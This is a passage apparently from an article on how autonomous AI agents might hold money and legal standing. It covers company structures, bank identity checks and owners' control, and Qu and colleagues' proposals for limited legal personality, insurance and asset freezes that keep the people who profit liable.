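A company also brings the most exposure, because sellers know whom to sue and a bank will generally want to identify the people who own or control the company before it opens an account. Those people can also overrule the agent, since they have the password to the bank account. If they stop paying the agent's bills, it can enforce its contract with them only if a court will hear a claim from a computer program. A developer who shares in the profits has more reason to keep paying, which is partly why Qu and colleagues expect early agents to share a wallet with their developers or pay them part of the agents' earnings.

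The law could give agents some of a company's powers directly. Qu and colleagues discuss a limited legal personality under which victims could sue an agent, courts could fine it, and regulators could require it to carry insurance. But they worry that the people who profit from an agent would use its legal status to avoid blame. They would prefer to let authorities freeze or seize the agent's funds while also keeping those people liable.

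If the law also let such an agent make contracts, the agent could presumably rent a building and open a bank account in its own name. By then it would be insured and known to the courts, and would have little reason to avoid ordinary money.
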